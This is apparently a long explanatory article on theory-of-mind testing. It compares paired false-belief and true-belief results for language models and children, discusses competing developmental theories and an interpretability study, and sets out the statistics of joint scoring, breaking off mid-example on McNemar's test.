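| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 76.0% | 58.0% | 67.0% |
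| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5% | 90.0% | 58.8% |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its average score improved, but its weaker half changed from false belief to true belief. Additional reasoning did not change o3-mini's average score, because it gained 37 points on false-belief items and lost 37 on true-belief items. A test with only false-belief items would have shown o3-mini improving from mediocre to almost perfect.

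Reasoning often pushes models towards attributing false beliefs, but not always. As de Haan and colleagues point out, o1 did better on true-belief items when it reasoned more. QwQ, also a reasoning model, had the opposite weakness to the other models.

Which half a model fails depends heavily on the test items. In the text version of GridToM, the benchmark with characters in three rooms, Llama 3.3 70B got every false-belief item and no true-belief items right. On ParaphrasedToMi, it got 44.5% of false-belief and 70% of true-belief questions right. Since this is the same model, its size and training can't explain the reversal. GPT-4o's weaker half also differs between the two tests, and GPT-4's weaker half in BigToM changed when the story stated the character's initial belief.

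Reasoning models can still make the older kind of mistake, which is to answer false-belief items wrongly because they replace a character's perspective with what they themselves know. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) identifies this as one of their errors, although it found that they did better than other models on questions about beliefs and intentions. They had no clear advantage on desires.

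### Do models recognise the test?

In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues reported that reasoning models working on Sally-Anne stories sometimes wrote that the story was a classic example of a false-belief test. Recognising the test could bias a model towards answering that the character holds a false belief, which would help on false-belief items and hurt on true-belief ones.

In the same study, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini had similar trouble to Claude with altered stories in which the character can see the object. None of the four solved the version in which the object sits *on* a container, and only GPT-5 got even partial credit when the containers were transparent.

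In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu should see it as soon as he returns, but Claude answered that he would look on the chest and, in its reasoning, called the story a "classic false belief task".

This looks like a model applying a memorised pattern, but Claude named the test only after writing that Adu didn't know about the move. The label may have described a conclusion Claude had already reached, and the mistake was failing to consider what Adu would see on his return. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reveal what produced its answer.

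De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the stories require picturing the scene. They add that recognising the test wouldn't explain why the models have also improved on other kinds of theory-of-mind task. This is a fair argument that recognition doesn't explain all of the models' success, but a model could have a general ability and still be misled by a familiar plot. People often make the same mistake with objects in plain view, so these stories are weak evidence either way. A better experiment would compare a model's true-belief accuracy when it names the test with its accuracy when it doesn't, using stories in which the character clearly watches the move.

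### How current are the models?

Most of this evidence is about models well behind the current frontier. The Trott battery results are for open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, and Trott and colleagues say leading closed models might well do better on their test. *CogBattery* also left out closed models, which include the strongest ones. The closed models in the planning study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were more than a year old by December 2026.

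*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (November 2026) says that large models now solve the false-belief task. It attributes this partly to a general mechanism for detecting divergence, which isn't specific to minds. If that mechanism sometimes responds when a belief and reality agree, it could also cause true-belief errors, though this is speculative.

The trend with size doesn't show how the strongest models would do on the Trott battery. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model got at least 75% on both halves with "goes to get", which suggests that the problem may disappear in larger models. It still failed nearly two thirds of the true-belief items with "thinks", however.

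## Does the result on a pair show whether theory of mind is present?

If psychologists scored children by pairs, many of the children who pass the standard false-belief test would fail. Children under four usually get the true-belief item right and the false-belief item wrong. From about four, many do the reverse. On the true-belief item, they say that Maxi will look in the old cupboard even though he watched his mother move the chocolate to the new one. Children don't consistently get both items right until about eight to ten. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) cites studies from several laboratories that found this U-shaped curve in true-belief accuracy, so it isn't specific to one set of stories.

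Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks*, gave 88 children aged three to six two true-belief items and two false-belief items. Fifty children got both false-belief items right, but 27 of those 50 got at least one true-belief item wrong, so only 23 of the 88 would pass if all four answers had to be right. Those 23 were on average about a month younger than the 27, so they hadn't simply reached a later stage.

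Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy (2022) traced the curve up to age ten in three studies with 232 children (*How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems*). The table gives the range across the three studies.

| Age | Passed false belief | Passed true belief |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years to 7 years 7 months | 86% to 95% | 41% to 57% |
| 7 years 8 months to 9 years 3 months | 100% | 48% to 63% |
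| 9 years 4 months to 10 years 11 months | 100% | 74% to 82% |

Nobody in the two older groups failed the false-belief item, so their joint score would equal their accuracy on the true-belief item, which psychologists added as an easy check.

Most of the children who failed seem to have had a definite, wrong answer in mind, so the figures near 50% don't mean that they were guessing. In the one study that gave each child two true-belief items, 86% got both right or both wrong, whereas guessing would produce that consistency only half the time.

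### Why do children start to fail the easy half?

William Fabricius and colleagues think that four- and five-year-olds don't have a concept of belief yet. On their theory, these children use perceptual access reasoning. They first assume that a character who can see something knows about it, and that one who can't see it doesn't. They then assume that a character who knows will act correctly, and that one who doesn't know will make a mistake.

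Children apply these rules to the current situation. If Maxi watches the move, goes out and comes back, the cupboards are closed and he can't see the chocolate. The child concludes that he doesn't know where it is and will go to the wrong cupboard. She doesn't understand that Maxi kept a belief about the chocolate while he was out of the room.

It is hard to imagine a six-year-old who reasons like this. *Three Perspectives on PAR* (Fabricius, 2022) discusses a commentator's example in which a girl watches her uncle put on a bear costume and chase her twin brother, who runs away crying. Fabricius replies that she may not understand that her brother thinks it's a bear. She may reason only that he can't see his uncle, so he doesn't know it's him and does the wrong thing. If so, she wouldn't predict his fear, though she would understand it once he ran.

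Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues think that children do understand beliefs from about four, and that the true-belief question confuses them. Maxi, the child and the experimenter all saw the chocolate move, so the answer is obvious and the experimenter evidently knows it. People also seldom ask what somebody thinks unless that person might be wrong, much as the word "thinks" pushed language models towards the original place. A child who has begun to wonder why people say things may decide she has missed something and look for a way Maxi could be mistaken. A three-year-old takes the question literally and gets it right. This is called the pragmatic account, after pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

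The table shows what each way of reasoning produces on a pair.

| How the child reasons | False-belief item | True-belief item: character leaves after the move and returns | True-belief item: character stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real location | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Uses perceptual access reasoning | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Understands beliefs but looks for a catch | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
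| Understands beliefs and takes the question at face value | Right | Right | Right |

If the character leaves and returns, the second and third rows give the same split pair. Both children get a joint score of zero, although only one of them understands beliefs.

The last column also matters for language models. In the pair from Gandhi and colleagues, Noor doesn't leave after the swap, so perceptual access reasoning gives the right answer on both halves. In the Trott battery, David watches the wine being moved and then goes out, so the same reasoning would give the wrong answer on the true-belief half.

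### The evidence before 2025

In earlier experiments by Rakoczy's group, children did well on true-belief tasks when there was no spoken question or when the experimenter warned them that a "baby question" was coming. Both results fit the pragmatic account.

Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues used road signs for a different comparison. A vehicle drives to one of two places, and a coloured sign at the crossing shows which. The vehicle then moves to the other place, and the driver either changes the sign or leaves it. If the driver changes the sign, asking which place it shows should be as trivial as asking about Maxi. But 82 of 87 children answered correctly, including 38 of the 40 who had failed at least one true-belief item.

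So an obvious question isn't enough to confuse children. The result is less useful for telling the two accounts apart, because a sign can't see anything, so perceptual access reasoning doesn't apply to it. The researchers also asked half of the children whether the character in the true-belief story had seen the move. This made no reliable difference, so the children probably hadn't assumed that the character was inattentive.

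Some of the evidence for Fabricius's account comes from stories with a third box, which gives two wrong places to choose from. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, told 85 four- and five-year-olds about Anna, who watches her father put chocolate in a blue box and then move it to a red one. After she leaves, he moves it to a white box. Anna should look in the red box, but a child who expects only that she will be wrong has no reason to choose red over blue.

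| Age | Red (where Anna last saw it) | Blue (where it started) | White (where it is) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 29% | 63% | 7% |
| Five | 57% | 33% | 9% |

Few children thought that Anna would find the chocolate straight away, yet most four-year-olds didn't choose the place where she had last seen it. This counts against the view that they were working out her belief. But it doesn't quite fit perceptual access reasoning either, because children who reason that way should choose red and blue about equally often.

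The wording may partly explain these answers. The experimenter asked where Anna watched her father put the chocolate "first", then where she would "first" look, so some children may have repeated their earlier answer. In a version about unexpected objects in a box, four-year-olds gave the belief answer 44% of the time and the irrelevant one 13% of the time, so the pattern depends heavily on the task.

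Fabricius considers a different result the most convincing. He and his colleagues classified six-year-olds by how they reasoned about beliefs, and asked their teachers how well they were adjusting to kindergarten. Those who used perceptual access reasoning were struggling, as were those who just named the real location. If failing true-belief items showed growing sensitivity to what speakers mean, one wouldn't expect the children who fail them to have trouble at school. However, the children who understood beliefs also had better inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a tempting response), which might help both in the classroom and on the tests.

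Nobody has yet shown why children start passing true-belief items again as they get older, and this is a gap in the pragmatic account too. If confusion about the question causes the failures, children should recover as they get better at working out what speakers intend. Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy tested this with metaphors, irony and sentences such as "Sarah hopes that Olli believes that she knows…". In their first study, each extra layer of mental states that a child could follow multiplied the odds of passing the true-belief item by 2.33. Neither of the next two studies replicated this, and understanding metaphor and irony didn't predict success in the study that measured it.

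### An experiment designed to decide between them

Schidelko and Rakoczy tried to test the two explanations independently. They tested 165 children aged four to seven. Each child heard an ordinary false-belief story and then two true-belief stories about a cat that watches someone move a flower from one box to another.

The first factor was whether the cat left after seeing the move. When the cat left, the experimenter asked where it would look "first" and didn't remind the child what it had seen. When the cat stayed, the experimenter gave the reminder and left "first" out of the question. Fabricius's theory implies that having the cat stay, giving the reminder and leaving out "first" should all help the child answer correctly.

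The second factor was whether the story included a cow that missed the move. When two characters know different things, asking about each of them makes sense, so the question about the cat should no longer seem like a trick.

The results are for the 117 children who had passed the ordinary false-belief story.

| Story | Perceptual access reasoning should | Children who understand beliefs should | True-belief result |
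|---|---|---|---|
| Cat alone, leaves | Fail | Look for a catch and fail | 20% correct, below chance |
| Cat alone, stays | Pass | Look for a catch, unless something else helps | Above chance |
| Cat and cow, cat leaves | Fail | Pass | Above chance |
| Cat and cow, cat stays | Pass | Pass | Above chance |

The second row is slightly awkward for the pragmatic account, because the question is as obvious as ever and the children still got it right. Schidelko and Rakoczy reply that removing the confusion needn't be the only way to help children. This is fair, but it means success in that condition could never have counted against their account. They also suggest that the word "first" hints at a second search, and so at a mistake, in which case dropping the word would reduce the confusion too. The experiment can't settle this because it changed the cat's movements, the reminder and the wording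 together.

The third row matters most. A child who uses perceptual access reasoning expects both the cow and the cat, which left and returned, to be wrong, and so answers correctly about the cow but not the cat. A child who names the real location answers correctly about the cat but not the cow. A child who uses only one of these methods therefore can't get both items right.

Schidelko and Rakoczy therefore scored the two-character stories jointly, giving credit only if the child was right about both animals. A child who guessed would get credit 1/4 of the time. The children scored significantly above that whether or not the cat left, even though this analysis included those who had failed the ordinary false-belief story.

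### How the children's errors differ from GPT-4's

The published counts also show how the errors fell within the stories. The table sets them beside GPT-4's results on backward-belief questions in BigToM.

| Respondent | Both right | Only true belief right | Only false belief right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, first story | 34 (83%) | 5 (12%) | 0 | 2 (5%) |
| Children, second story | 28 (68%) | 2 (5%) | 6 (15%) | 5 (12%) |
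| GPT-4 | 40% | 46% | 13% | 1% |

The children's errors tended to occur together. In the first story, both children who were wrong about the cat were also wrong about the cow, so the joint score was at its upper limit. In the second, about two children would have failed both items if their errors were independent, but five did. GPT-4 usually failed by giving the same answer twice, whereas some of the children may have lost track of the story or mixed up the animals.

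The comparison is loose because the children answered two questions about one story, while GPT-4 answered the same question about two stories. A child who realised that the animals should go to different boxes could get both answers right half the time by guessing, but 34 out of 41 is far more than half.

The table probably covers one of the four conditions, though this isn't clear. The caption gives the number of children as 165, but only about half of them heard a story with two characters, and the counts for each story add up to 41, which is about the number of children in each condition.

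It matters which condition the table covers, because perceptual access reasoning gets both answers right if the cat stays. The children in the table got 83% of the false-belief questions right, closer to the 84% reported for the condition where the cat stays than to the 80% for the condition where it leaves. But the correlation between the two answers in the second story is about 0.46, much closer to the 0.44 reported for the condition where the cat leaves than to the 0.22 for the other. The reported correlations, unlike the 0.46, are adjusted for age. The table is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the theories, though the above-chance joint scores don't depend on it.

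### Fabricius's reanalysis

In 2026 Fabricius published a reanalysis of the condition in which the cat leaves and the cow misses the move. According to Rakoczy and Schidelko's October 2026 reply, he argued that the oldest children had raised the average. The seven-and-a-half-year-olds scored 0.90, while the four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 0.55, which didn't differ from chance. One would expect this if only the older children understood beliefs.

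Rakoczy and Schidelko object that he included children who had failed the ordinary false-belief story. They think only children who passed it are relevant, because the puzzle is why children fail true-belief items once they pass false-belief ones. Among these children, every age group got at least 75% of the true-belief questions right, with no effect of age.

That seems the right group for their question, but it includes very few children. With 165 children spread evenly over four conditions and four age groups, the crucial condition had about ten children in each age group. The youngest group had the most who failed the first story, and the two sides disagree about perhaps half a dozen four-year-olds.

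The excluded children's results are also puzzling. If six of ten four-year-olds passed the first story and then got 75% of the true-belief questions right, the four excluded children must have got only 25% right for the whole group to average 55%. Yet under both theories, children who fail false-belief items name the real location, which is the correct answer for the cat. Perhaps a story with two animals was too hard for them to follow.

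Rakoczy and Schidelko concede that their analysis of this condition was exploratory, since they hadn't spelled out its importance when they registered their plans. They also say that no simpler rule could produce both correct answers, but this is true only if a child uses the same rule for both animals. On Fabricius's theory, children can still fall back on naming the real location, and a reminder of what the cat saw can stop them from treating its return as a new situation. Asking about a cow that missed the move might remind them. A child could then get both answers right without a concept of belief, although the theory would need to predict when this happens.

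The two sides may be able to compromise. Rakoczy and Schidelko accept that children might understand beliefs and still sometimes use perceptual access reasoning as a shortcut. They still reject the claim that four- and five-year-olds can't reason about beliefs, and the present evidence somewhat favours them. Either way, failing a true-belief item is weak evidence that a child has no theory of mind, because small changes to the story turn a 20% pass rate into success.

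Fabricius also argues that even if confusing questions explained every true-belief failure, passing the ordinary false-belief test would still be compatible with perceptual access reasoning. The standard view would then be, in his words, "unchallenged, but unsupported".

### What does passing both halves show?

A language model that answers both items in a pair correctly has evidently distinguished a character who knows about the change from one who doesn't, but it may have done so in a way that isn't specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) investigated this by looking inside two models in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*.

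The researchers concentrated on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the word a model is currently processing. Their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has 1,920 of them. They ran the model on one story, recorded a head's output at the end of the prompt, and inserted that output while the model processed a matched story. If the answer shifted, that head carried information about the difference between the two stories.

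In one pair of items, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice sees the truck move in one version and has already left in the other. The versions differ both in whether her belief is out of date and in which street is the right answer. Sahin and colleagues separated these differences, for instance by exchanging the streets in one version so that Alice's belief could be out of date without changing the right answer.

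The two differences mostly involved separate heads. The heads that responded to whether the belief was out of date were concentrated in layers 29 to 35 of the network's 48, and the heads that responded to the answer were concentrated in layers 36 to 46. The sum of the two sets of effects closely matched the effects for ordinary pairs, with a correlation of 0.98. A second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, gave similar results.

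Sahin and colleagues then used two tasks that don't involve anyone's beliefs. In the first, a camera replaces Alice. A photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the model has to say which street the picture shows. The second uses short Python programs in which one list is either a copy of another, so it keeps its old value when the original changes, or a second name for the same list, so it changes too.

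Mostly the same heads separated up-to-date cases from out-of-date ones in all three tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.87 with the pattern for code.

The researchers also took the average difference between up-to-date and out-of-date cases in 22 of these heads, and added it while the model answered belief questions. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the wrong answer, compared with a random change of the same size. Shifts are in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. A shift of 7 changes the odds about a thousandfold.

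| Where the difference came from | Shift in answers about beliefs |
|---|---|
| Belief stories | 20.9 |
| Photograph stories | 23.2 |
| Python programs | 15.6 |

A signal taken from photographs changed the model's answers about Alice at least as much as the belief signal, which was taken from stories about her. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. The belief signal had 68% as much effect as the photograph signal on photograph questions, and 36% as much effect as the code signal on code.

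The object ends up in the same place in both halves of the pair, so the experimenter can't change where Sally thinks it is without also changing whether she is right. A model can therefore pass by working out whether a record of the world is out of date, then giving the old value if it is and the current value if it isn't. The same method works whether the record is Sally's belief, a photograph or a Python list. Requiring correct answers to both items doesn't rule out this method, because it gets both right.

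Giving a model the photograph version of each pair would at least show whether belief items are harder for it. If it scored the same on both versions, its joint score on beliefs would not be evidence of an ability specific to minds, though the model could still have a theory of mind.

The study is limited to two models well behind the current frontier and to three templates for its belief and photograph stories. In those stories the out-of-date answer is always the first place mentioned, so part of the transfer between the two kinds of story could be a preference for that place. The researchers varied the answer's position in the Python programs, and there the heads' activity tracked whether the list was out of date much more closely than where the answer appeared. Sahin and colleagues also point out that they may have missed circuits that deal only with beliefs.

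A model that uses a general mechanism may still have a theory of mind. In the study with road signs, children who passed the false-belief items also tended to pass the false-sign item (correlation of 0.46). Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues take this as support for the standard view, because they think understanding beliefs depends on a broader understanding of how one thing can represent another.

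They wouldn't say the same about photographs, because an old photograph correctly shows how things were, while a false sign, like a false belief, is wrong about how things are now. Children master false-belief and photograph tasks at about the same age, but success on one isn't correlated with success on the other. In adults, a region near the back of the brain's right side responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. The two language models seem to treat beliefs and photographs much more alike than people do. Sahin and colleagues didn't test signs, which would be a closer match to beliefs.

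Beliefs also change in ways that photographs don't. Sally may revise her belief without seeing anything if somebody tells her, rightly or wrongly, that the marble has moved. Two people in the same room can hold different beliefs about the same marble, as the cat and the cow did about the flower. A model would then have to work out whose belief is out of date and keep track of each belief as people talk. Sahin and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the same heads handle these cases.

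## How much statistical power does the joint score cost?

The joint score treats a pair with one correct answer the same as a pair with none, so it records less about each pair than mean accuracy does. A researcher may need more pairs to show that one model is better than another. Statistical power is the probability that a test of a given size detects a difference that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

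For pairs, the joint score usually reduces power only a little. The reduction can be very large when a model has to get eight or sixteen answers right.

### How precise is a joint score?

Each pair either earns credit or doesn't, so the joint score behaves like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. The true joint score, *J*, is the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar pairs. If a benchmark has *N* independent pairs, the variance of the measured score is *J*(1 − *J*)/*N*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating benchmark questions this way, as a sample from a much larger, unseen population.

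GPT-4 scored 40% on BigToM's 200 backward-belief pairs. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 33% to 47%.

If two models never get both items in a pair wrong, the joint score is mean accuracy on a different scale. The difference between the models is twice as large on the joint score, but so is its standard error. A statistical test therefore gives the same result with either score, and the joint score loses no power. GPT-4 got both items wrong in only about 1% of these pairs, and the standard error of its mean accuracy is 1.8 points, about half the joint score's 3.5.

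This equivalence holds only if the analysis of mean accuracy also treats each pair as one observation. Many researchers would instead treat the 200 pairs as 400 separate items, which gives the wrong standard error because the two answers in a pair are related. The table shows the size of the mistake for two models with the same joint score.

| Model | Joint score | Mean accuracy | Standard error from 400 items | Standard error from 200 pairs |
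|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 69.5% | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |
| LLaMA-65B | 40% | 54.5% | 2.5 points | 3.0 points |

GPT-4 tended to fail one item in a matched pair when it passed the other, so its average score varies less than the average of 400 independent answers would. LLaMA-65B tended to get both items right or both wrong, so its average varies more.

### The cost when errors are independent

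Suppose instead that a model answers each item correctly with probability *p*, independently of the other item in the pair. It then fails both items in (1 − *p*)² of pairs, and using the joint score does reduce statistical power somewhat.

Comparing the two scores requires knowing the variance of each and how much each score rises when the model improves. The number of pairs needed to detect a small improvement is proportional to the variance divided by the square of that rise.

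| | Mean accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | *p* | *p*² |
| Variance for one pair | *p*(1 − *p*)/2 | *p*²(1 − *p*²) |
| Rise for a small increase in *p* | 1 × the increase | 2*p* × the increase |
| Variance ÷ square of the rise | *p*(1 − *p*)/2 | (1 − *p*²)/4 |

The joint score's efficiency is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is the mean-accuracy entry in the last row divided by the joint-score entry. At *p* = 0.5 this is 67%, so 100 pairs scored jointly are as informative as 67 pairs scored by mean accuracy. If accuracy rises from 50% to 51%, both scores rise by about one point, but the standard deviation for a single pair is 43 points for the joint score and 35 for mean accuracy.

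At *p* = 0.9 the efficiency is 95%. The joint score is still noisier, but it now rises by about 1.8 points for each point of accuracy, which makes up for most of the extra noise.

For sets of *k* answers that must all be right, the same steps give an efficiency of *k* · *p*^(*k*−1) · (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*^*k*).

| Accuracy on each answer | 2 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 3% | 0.02% |
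| 80% | 89% | 40% | 12% |
| 90% | 95% | 67% | 40% |
| 95% | 97% | 83% | 66% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 93% |

The joint score therefore loses the most statistical power with weak models and long sets. Comparing two models that are each right 99% of the time loses little power, even if all sixteen answers in a set must be correct. For a model that is barely better than guessing, requiring eight correct answers wastes nearly all the data.

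### Two sample sizes

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model with 60% accuracy is doing better than a guesser who tosses a separate coin for each item. The researcher uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly credit a guesser one time in 20, and wants 80% power. The usual formula is

*N* = ((1.645 × *s*₀ + 0.842 × *s*₁)/gap)²

Here *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the standard deviations for one pair under guessing and under 60% accuracy. The two constants are the normal-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power.

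- By mean accuracy, the gap is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and the standard deviations are 0.354 and 0.346. The researcher needs 77 pairs.
- By joint score, the gap is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, and the standard deviations are 0.433 and 0.480. The researcher needs 103 pairs.

The second example compares two good models, one right 85% of the time and the other 90%, tested on separate samples of pairs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of pairs needed per model is (1.960 + 0.842)² times the sum of the two variances, divided by the square of the gap. Comparing mean accuracy takes 342 pairs per model. The joint scores would be 72.25% and 81%, and comparing them takes 364 pairs per model, about 6% more.

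Adding 26 or 22 pairs takes little work when testing language models, since a computer can write and score them. It is harder in research on children, who can each answer only a few questions before they get tired. If every child answers one pair, the first comparison needs 26 more children.

Most existing benchmarks are small, whichever score they use. The next table gives the smallest difference between two models' joint scores that a study would detect 80% of the time, assuming both scores are near 75% and the models answered separate samples.

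| Pairs or sets per model | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 40 | 27 points |
| 200 | 12 points |
| 500 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points |

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which 969 independent questions are enough to detect a difference of 3 points. That example assumes both models answer the same questions and the researcher scores each answer by its probability. All-or-nothing scores on separate samples are noisier, so a researcher with 1,000 pairs can detect only differences larger than 3 points.

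### When more pairs don't help

These sample sizes assume independent errors. When a model has a strong response bias, or when two models differ mainly in how often they get both items wrong, the joint score can miss a real difference no matter how many pairs are used.

GPT-4 and LLaMA-65B, for example, have the same joint score, so a test comparing their joint scores would find no difference. But their mean accuracies differ by 4.3 standard errors, even if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same pairs.

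The usual 25% benchmark for guessing causes a similar problem. On items with "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was somewhat sensitive to what the character had seen, but its joint score couldn't exceed 19%, so comparing that score with 25% would never reveal the sensitivity. Comparing mean accuracy with 50% could, because guessers average 50% regardless of their bias.

The joint score is sometimes more sensitive than mean accuracy. On GridToM, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's mean accuracy looked like random guessing, but its joint score was nearly 13 standard errors below what random guessing would produce.

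### Models tied at zero

A test has a floor effect when respondents of quite different ability all get the lowest score. This may have happened with the models that solved none of Kosinski's 40 tasks.

If one model gets 50% of the prompts right and another gets 70%, with independent errors, the first would almost never solve a task, and the second would solve about one in 300. With 40 tasks, there is an 87% chance that both score zero. But their average accuracy over the 640 prompts would differ by 20 points, which is more than seven standard errors.

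The simple formula for the standard error also fails when the score is zero. *J*(1 − *J*)/*N* is then zero, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if 40 failures proved that the model could never solve such a task. The Wilson interval, which behaves better with small samples and extreme scores, runs from 0% to 8.8%. If errors were independent, a model that solved 8.8% of tasks would answer 86% of the prompts correctly, so a score of zero is compatible with fairly high accuracy on individual prompts.

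Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the simple formula more generally. It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, and benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions often don't meet that condition. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on repeatedly resampling the data also performed poorly, while other standard methods and Bayesian ones were much more reliable.

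Because weak models score close to zero on the all-correct score, it also takes many more sets to show that one is better than guessing. For a model with 60% accuracy, a test of mean accuracy needs about 20 sets of eight answers. A test of the all-correct score needs about 330, because the model would get all eight answers right in only 1.7% of sets, compared with 0.4% for a guesser.

Near the top of the scale, requiring sixteen correct answers widens the gap between 95% and 99% accuracy from 4 points to 41. The larger gap is easier to see on a chart but isn't stronger evidence, because on 40 tasks with independent errors, both gaps are a little over four standard errors.

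When each item has only two possible answers, the floor mainly affects models with a strong bias. Their joint scores can stay near zero even when a newer version does much better on one half of each pair.

### What counts as one observation?

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. The Trott battery's 192 items are 16 versions of each of 12 stories. If a model has trouble with the story about David's wine, perhaps because it strongly associates wine with fridges, that trouble can affect all 16 versions. A researcher who treats the items as 192 separate stories will probably be too confident about how the model would do on new ones.

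Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster. If each cluster has *m* items and the scores of any two items in it have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent items. When *ρ* is 1, the extra versions add no information, so the battery gives only as much information as 12 independent items.

Miller measured the effect on three ordinary benchmarks using Anthropic's models. The table compares naive standard errors with clustered ones, which account for the correlation.

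| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ naive standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |

MGSM is the most similar to the Trott battery, since each of its 250 problems appears in ten versions. Its ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The next table shows what various correlations would mean for a model that gets 75% of the Trott battery right.

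| Correlation within a story | Equivalent number of independent items | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | ±6 points |
| 0.28, as in MGSM | 37 | ±14 points |
| 1 | 12 | ±24 points |

The true correlation could be lower than in MGSM because Trott and colleagues balanced the versions. A model that always names the last place mentioned gets exactly 8 of the 16 versions right in every story. Its total would hardly change with new stories, so the naive standard error would be too large. Researchers therefore have to calculate the correlation from the answers instead of applying a fixed correction.

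For every two answers from the same cluster, Miller's formula multiplies their differences from the overall average and adds the product to the naive variance. The standard error grows when answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, because the products are then mostly positive, and shrinks when the answers tend to offset each other, as GPT-4's did within pairs.

Scoring each pair as one unit accounts for the dependence between its two items, but pairs can still depend on each other. The Trott battery contains 96 pairs of true-belief and false-belief items, eight from each story, so an analysis of the joint score also needs to cluster by story. FANToM has 870 sets of questions about 256 conversations, and sets about the same conversation may also be related.

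Clustering can't fully correct the standard errors on a test with 12 stories, because the formula relies on having many clusters. Writing more stories would help far more than adding a seventeenth version of each existing one.

A common alternative to the formula is to draw whole clusters at random many times and see how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because paraphrases of a question aren't independent. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library that makes paired and clustered comparisons easy, using methods that are all decades old.

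### Asking the same question again

A second source of noise is that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kosinski sampled 1,000 answers from GPT-4 about the open bag and found a success rate of 88.5%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. That estimate is precise, but it covers only one prompt, so more samples would not show how GPT-4 handles other stories.

Even so, repeated sampling can make a benchmark score more precise. Miller divides a score's variance into the part from the choice of questions and the part from the randomness of the answers. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the second part. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers typically contributes more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging can be worthwhile.

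A researcher who can read the probability a model gives to each answer doesn't need to sample answers. The model answers the two items of a pair in separate sessions, so its chance of getting both right is the product of the probabilities it gives to the two right answers. If those are 0.9 on the false-belief item and 0.6 on the true-belief item, the pair adds 0.54 to the joint score instead of 1 or 0.

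In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Using probabilities instead of one sampled answer reduces the variance of mean accuracy by two thirds. It reduces the variance of the joint score by about three quarters if the two probabilities in a pair are unrelated. This method doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering, because its answer then depends on reasoning that varies between attempts. Such models have to be sampled repeatedly instead.

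Kosinski instead removed most of the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to its lowest value. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. The model would then nearly always get right a prompt that it previously got right 88.5% of the time, and nearly always get wrong one that it previously got right 45% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, and resampling can't reduce it. The lowest temperature is reasonable for finding the model's preferred answer, but it doesn't make 40 tasks more informative about other tasks.

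### Two models on the same pairs

The sample sizes above assumed that each model answered different pairs, but researchers nearly always give every model the same ones. This can reduce the number of pairs needed by more than joint scoring increases it. If the same pairs are hard for two models, the difficulty of those pairs largely cancels out when the researcher compares the models pair by pair.

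For the joint score, the standard method is McNemar's test. Suppose that two models answer the same 200 pairs, with these results:

| | Model B passes | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A passes** | 128 | 22 |
| **Model A fails** | 8 | 42 |

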